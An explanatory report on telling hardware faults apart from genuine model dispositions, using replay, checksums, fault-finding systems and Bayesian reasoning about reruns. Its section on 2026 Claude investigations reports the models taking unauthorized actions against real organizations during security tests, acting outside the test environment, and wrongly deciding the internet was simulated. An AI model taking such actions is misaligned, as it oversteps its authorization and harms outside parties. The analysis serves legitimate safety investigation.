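A disposition is part of a model's weights, so if an investigator copies the weights to another machine and gives the model the same prompt, the behavior should return at about the same rate. A hardware fault that happens while the model is answering either recurs only on the original machine or doesn't recur.

The basic test is therefore to repeat the prompt with the same weights, first on the original machine and then on others.

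| Cause of the odd behavior | Same machine again | Another machine, fresh copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | returns at some rate | returns at about the same rate |
| Soft error in one calculation | does not return | does not return |
| Damaged copy of the weights in one machine's memory | can return until someone reloads the weights | does not return |
| Persistent defect | can return, often or very rarely | does not return |
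| Damage saved in the checkpoint | can return | can return |
| Software bug | can return | can return if the software and the type of chip are the same |

The last two causes can be mistaken for a disposition of the model. Running the model on a different type of chip helps identify some software bugs. For example, the compiler error that affected Claude in 2025 could recur on another TPU but not on a GPU.

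### Damage saved in a checkpoint

Moving a model to another machine won't reveal damage saved in its checkpoint, because every copy of the checkpoint contains the same damage. The behavior it causes is in practice a disposition of the model like any other, except that it came from a hardware fault.

A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can reveal some of this damage because changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If a developer computed a hash when training ended and the weights no longer match it, something altered them afterward. But a hash can't reveal an error made during training, because the developer would have computed it from weights that were already wrong.

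To find that kind of error, the developer replays the training from an earlier checkpoint, using the same data in the same order on other machines, and checks whether the new weights match the old ones bit for bit. How far back to start depends on how often the defect visibly disturbs the loss. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a defect that does so in every attempt spoils at most one checkpoint before engineers notice, while one that does so in 0.01 percent of attempts could go unnoticed for about 10,000 steps and spoil ten checkpoints or more.

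A mismatch would show that the two runs differed, but not that the error caused the behavior. Ma and colleagues found that one small disturbance makes the weights of two runs drift steadily apart, so a large share of the weights might differ. The developer would also have to test the replayed model. If it behaves the same odd way, the hardware error isn't needed to explain the behavior. If it doesn't, the error may have made the difference, but perhaps only in the way a different random seed would have.

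### Google's replay of suspicious steps

Companies that train large models have built systems to catch faulty chips as they work. On earlier training runs, Google could need many hours to find a machine that was silently corrupting data. Engineers had to stop the job and redo a large number of steps that might have been wrong. For Gemini 2.5, the company automated the search:

1. The software watches the training metrics and picks out any step that looks suspicious.
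2. It repeats that step immediately by deterministic replay, meaning under conditions in which healthy chips must produce exactly the same bits.
3. It compares checksums from each device. A checksum is a short number computed from a long list of values, so the software can compare results without copying all of them.
4. It traces the corruption to a chip and removes that chip from the job.

The search usually takes a few minutes and adds little computation. It repeated 0.25 percent of steps, while replays and rollbacks for debugging the model accounted for about 4.5 percent.

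The method misses errors that leave the metrics looking normal, and it may also miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer twice. Google doesn't explain exactly which checksums it compares. If the software compares only two attempts on the same chip, the two wrong answers would match and the defect would go undetected. Comparing different chips doing the same work would avoid that problem.

### AEGIS: a cheap check, then an exact one

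ByteDance's AEGIS checks calculations as they happen, without first needing a suspicious metric. It uses shortcuts that take much less computation than running the calculations twice.

The main shortcut is for matrix multiplication. Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. There is another way to get those two totals. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by that pair gives

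1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a faulty chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 97, and the totals would no longer match. The check saves more computation on larger matrices. For two 4,000-by-4,000 matrices, the full product takes 64 billion multiplications, while the check takes 16 million.

Rounding makes the check harder because totals from 16-bit results rarely match, even on a healthy chip. The chip adds up each product in 32 bits before rounding it to 16, so Lei and colleagues take their totals from the 32-bit values. They tested this by adding artificial errors about as large as the usual 32-bit mismatch. The check caught 98 percent of them with 32-bit values and none with 16-bit values. With 16-bit values, an error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be as easy to detect.

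A mismatch in the totals is only a reason to look more closely. AEGIS then follows these steps:

1. It compares the mismatch with a limit based on recent mismatches of the same kind. The limit doubles after an alarm and falls again after a quiet period.
2. If the mismatch is over the limit, the software saves the few rows or columns needed to repeat the suspicious part.
3. When the GPU would otherwise be idle, waiting for data from another part of the cluster, the software repeats that part and compares the two results bit by bit.
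4. If they differ, it reports the GPU, and engineers can restart from an earlier checkpoint without it.

When training software already does a calculation twice, AEGIS compares a fingerprint of each result. It only needs to check the last calculation in a chain, because an error that matters will have changed the final result.

Turning on every check slowed training by at most 2.6 percent. When ByteDance ran the matrix and attention checks on only a sample of calculations, the slowdown fell to 0.86 percent, but more errors went undetected.

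An exact comparison of two runs of the same calculation can also find a mismatch on working hardware, as happened in one case when a bug in the training software wrote data to the wrong part of memory. AEGIS also issues a weaker kind of warning when one GPU's mismatches are far larger than those of other GPUs doing the same work. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs that engineers later confirmed as faulty. Three others came early in training, when unusual values are common, and may have been false alarms.

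The software could also mistake a defect for rounding. If a defect produced the same wrong product twice, the exact comparison would find no difference. ByteDance's confirmed defects were erratic, which made them easier to catch this way.

### SDCHunter: two halves of a cluster

SDCHunter, the diagnostic system that Zheng and colleagues built at ByteDance, starts after a visible problem, such as a crash or a loss spike. It relies on how large jobs divide their work. The cluster holds many copies of the model. Each copy normally trains on different data and is split across groups of GPUs that handle successive layers.

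1. The software returns to the latest checkpoint and divides the copies into two halves. Both halves get the same data.
2. It computes hashes of the numbers that pass from one group of layers to the next. On healthy hardware, the hashes from the two halves match.
3. A mismatch shows which part of the cluster to suspect. If the software can't tell which half is wrong, it runs a third copy on spare machines and looks for the odd one out.
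4. Engineers remove the suspect machines, and training resumes on the rest.
5. Away from the main job, the software replays the bad step on the suspect machines and on healthy ones. It compares them layer by layer until it finds the first difference, and traces that to a GPU.
6. It repeats the same work on that GPU many times to confirm the defect.

The first search replays fewer than 100 training steps, and the job can resume within an hour. Finding and confirming the faulty GPU takes less than another hour, but used to take engineers days. The hashes add less than 4 percent to the running time.

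Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter covered every confirmed defective GPU in their production records. That result is partly circular because SDCHunter appears to have helped find those GPUs. Its 91 percent detection rate for simulated faults is more informative. The method would fail if every copy were wrong in exactly the same way, but independent defects are unlikely to cause that.

A larger gap is that SDCHunter's search starts only if someone notices a symptom. Most of the incidents AEGIS confirmed caused no visible failure, so SDCHunter alone would probably have missed them.

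### Passing a diagnostic test proves little

Investigators usually try to rule out a fault in a suspect machine by running the manufacturer's diagnostics. These took hours and caught only two of ByteDance's eight faulty machines. For ByteRobust, another fault-finding system, the developers had reported a success rate of about 70 percent. Lei and colleagues think they found a lower rate because ByteDance's stress tests had already removed the obviously bad machines.

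In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, hardware tools found 30 percent of the defective GPUs and the popular stress test GPU-Burn found 20 percent. A program that searches for inputs likely to expose errors found 37.5 percent. These tools miss defects when they don't run the calculations that trigger them with the right values.

A clean result should therefore change an investigator's mind only slightly. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a machine is defective, and the test catches a quarter of defective machines and never accuses a healthy one. After a clean result, the chance is still

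(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43 percent.

### Why healthy machines disagree

Comparing machines is useful only if healthy ones give the same answer, and by default they often don't, mainly because of rounding. In bfloat16, numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. If a chip adds 1 to 256 and then adds 1 again, rounding each time, it gets 256. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258, which is also correct under the format's rules.

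Many ordinary events change the order of additions. If a network card fails or a connection slows down, the communication software may combine the machines' results in a different order. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model over several network layouts and got slightly different losses. Moving a job to a smaller cluster for testing has a similar effect, and so does grouping a user's request with different requests. Random sampling adds another difference unless the investigator reuses the original seed.

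Heavy monitoring can make a hardware fault harder to diagnose. At ByteDance, it hid some errors on defective GPUs, probably by changing the timing of their work, and produced new anomalies, including NaNs that had not occurred in the original run. Checking the output of every operation also made training nearly eight times as slow, so an error that took hours to reproduce could take days.

ByteDance runs operations and communication in a fixed order and makes random choices repeatable. These settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent. The company keeps them on during normal training, because switching them on only after an anomaly would change the calculation engineers were trying to repeat.

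When a finished model is running, its result for one request can also depend on the other requests processed with it. Zheng and colleagues point to methods that prevent this, though they say such methods often overlook differences caused by communication between machines. Another method, TBIK, keeps the arithmetic identical when developers split a model across a different number of GPUs, so an investigator could replay an answer exactly without rebuilding the original server setup.

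### Checking an answer against a healthy machine

Even without exact replay, an investigator can test whether a healthy copy of the model could plausibly have written an answer. The investigator gives the copy the original prompt and the recorded answer, and the copy computes how likely each token was, given everything before it. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the text already exists and the copy can process all the tokens together.

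If the strange words had ordinary probabilities in a healthy copy of the model, such as 20 percent, no fault is needed to explain them. A token with almost no probability in the healthy copy is more suspicious, especially since sampling software often discards the least likely tokens before choosing. Small differences in probability between copies are normal, and even a large one can come from software, as may have happened in the LongCat-Next training runs. An unlikely token therefore suggests a calculation error but doesn't show that the chip caused it.

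The investigator should look for the first unlikely token, since the tokens after it may only continue from the mistake. The method can also miss a fault. If a fault changed the plus sign to a minus sign in the earlier example, a healthy machine would still give the minus sign a probability of about 40 percent.

### What a hundred reruns can show

Most investigators will have to rerun the prompt many times and count how often the behavior returns. If it never does, what they can conclude depends on how often a model with a real disposition toward the behavior would show it.

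Suppose a model gives one strange answer, and the investigator starts with a 1 percent chance that a one-off fault caused it and a 99 percent chance that a disposition did. The investigator then runs the same prompt 100 times on healthy machines and never sees the behavior. A one-off fault would not return, so this is what the fault explanation predicts. If a disposition would appear in a share *p* of runs, the chance of never seeing it in 100 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^100. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault is now

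0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − *p*)^100).

| How often a disposition would appear | Chance of missing it in 100 runs | Chance that it was a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs | 0.6% | 63% |
| 1% of runs | 37% | 3% |
| 0.1% of runs | 90% | 1.1% |

A hundred reruns without a recurrence make a fault the more likely explanation in the first row but barely change the odds in the last row. The investigator would need about 510 reruns without a recurrence to reach a 63 percent probability of a fault if the disposition appears in 1 percent of runs. An investigator who thought the 5 percent and 1 percent rates equally likely would put the probability of a fault at only about 5 percent after 100 such reruns.

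The starting figure of 1 percent matters just as much, and it is an assumption. The true share of strange answers caused by one-off faults could be far lower. If it were 1 in 10,000, the 63 percent in the first row would fall to 1.7 percent.

A single recurrence on another machine is much stronger evidence. If a one-off fault caused the first strange answer, a separate cause must have happened to produce the same behavior the second time. Suppose the chance of that coincidence is one in a million, and a disposition in the model would appear in 5 percent of runs. If the behavior then recurred in a single rerun, the probability of a one-off fault would fall from 1 percent to about 1 in 5 million. The recurrence would not rule out software bugs or damage saved in the checkpoint.

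To distinguish a soft error from a persistent defect, investigators have to rerun the work on the original machine, because neither would recur on other machines. Even then, a defect that very rarely causes errors may not cause one during the rerun.

### The 2026 investigations of Claude

The investigations into Claude's unauthorized actions during security tests in 2026 are a useful case because investigators reproduced the behavior many times. The evidence strongly suggests that the behavior came from the models themselves rather than a hardware fault.

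Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even if a separate one-off fault had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such conduct in any run, the chance of it happening in nine of 43 runs would be less than one in a quintillion (10^18).

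That calculation doesn't cover a defective machine that handled several of the runs, or damage saved in the weights, but later experiments make those explanations unlikely too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in a simulated recreation of the test, and that models from other companies showed similar results. Those models have different weights, so a hardware error in the training of Mythos 5 can't explain what they did.

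Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents. The company investigated three of them in depth, and in each case the conduct or the reasoning behind it returned:

| Model | What investigators repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | the original test | all four affected runs went after the same outside system |
| | parts of one run | the model acted against that system in about 69% of replays |
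| Claude Mythos 5 | an early part of the run | the model acted outside the test environment in roughly 74–89% of replays |
| | a simulated version of the test | the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time |
| Unreleased research model | its reasoning about whether the internet was real | the model wrongly concluded that it was a simulation in 75% of replays |

A replay that starts partway through a run may not rule out an earlier hardware fault. If a fault had changed an early word, the wrong word would still be in the transcript, and the model might continue from it in every replay. Anthropic similarly warns that a model may misbehave in a replay partly because it is continuing harmful behavior from earlier in the transcript. Tests that start from the beginning avoid this problem, so the four Opus 4.7 runs and the simulated version of the Mythos 5 test are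 better evidence against a fault.

The models also responded to the meaning of what they read. In the original Opus 4.7 transcript, the model acted against the outside system in about 69 percent of replays. When Anthropic added a notice from that system forbidding access, the rate fell to 23 percent, and with a clear prohibition from the user it fell to zero. An official record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A defective circuit would be very unlikely to respond to prohibitions but not to evidence that the company was real.

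An investigator could easily mistake chance for a hardware fault. In the original run, the research model recognized that the company it was attacking was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts. Ordinary sampling is enough to explain such a rare outcome, but an investigator who ran only 20 replays would have had about a one-in-three chance of never seeing the model stop.

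The published methods focus on the models rather than the hardware. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines how alignment failures contributed to the incident. The summary of the technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues describes simulated tests and an analysis of the model's reasoning, but doesn't mention a hardware check. Anthropic lists four methods, none of which tests the hardware: reading the model's reasoning, asking it follow-up questions, examining its internal activations and replaying edited transcripts. Because the behavior recurred so often, a hardware check would probably have added little. It would matter much more if a model did something alarming only once.

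### Records an investigator would need

An investigator can run these tests only if someone has kept enough information about the original answer:

- The exact weights and their hash, preferably including a hash of the copy in the accelerator's memory. The file on disk may be intact even if the loaded copy is damaged.
- The full prompt, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and anything that tools returned.
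- The sampling seed and settings, so that the software can make the same random choices again.
- The versions of the serving software, compiler and drivers, along with the way the software grouped requests and divided the model between chips.
- The identity of the machine and accelerators that produced each part of the answer. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a run that long could involve several machines.
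- The probability of each chosen token and of its closest competitors, to compare with those from a healthy machine.

Engineers should save these records, and ideally the contents of the accelerator's memory, before restarting the machine. A restart erases any damaged copy of the weights from memory, and on one of ByteDance's GPUs it hid a persistent defect for a month. Zheng and colleagues recommend saving the exact workload that triggered an alert and replaying it on the suspect GPU, because no fixed length of stress test is enough to rule out a fault in a GPU that fails only rarely.
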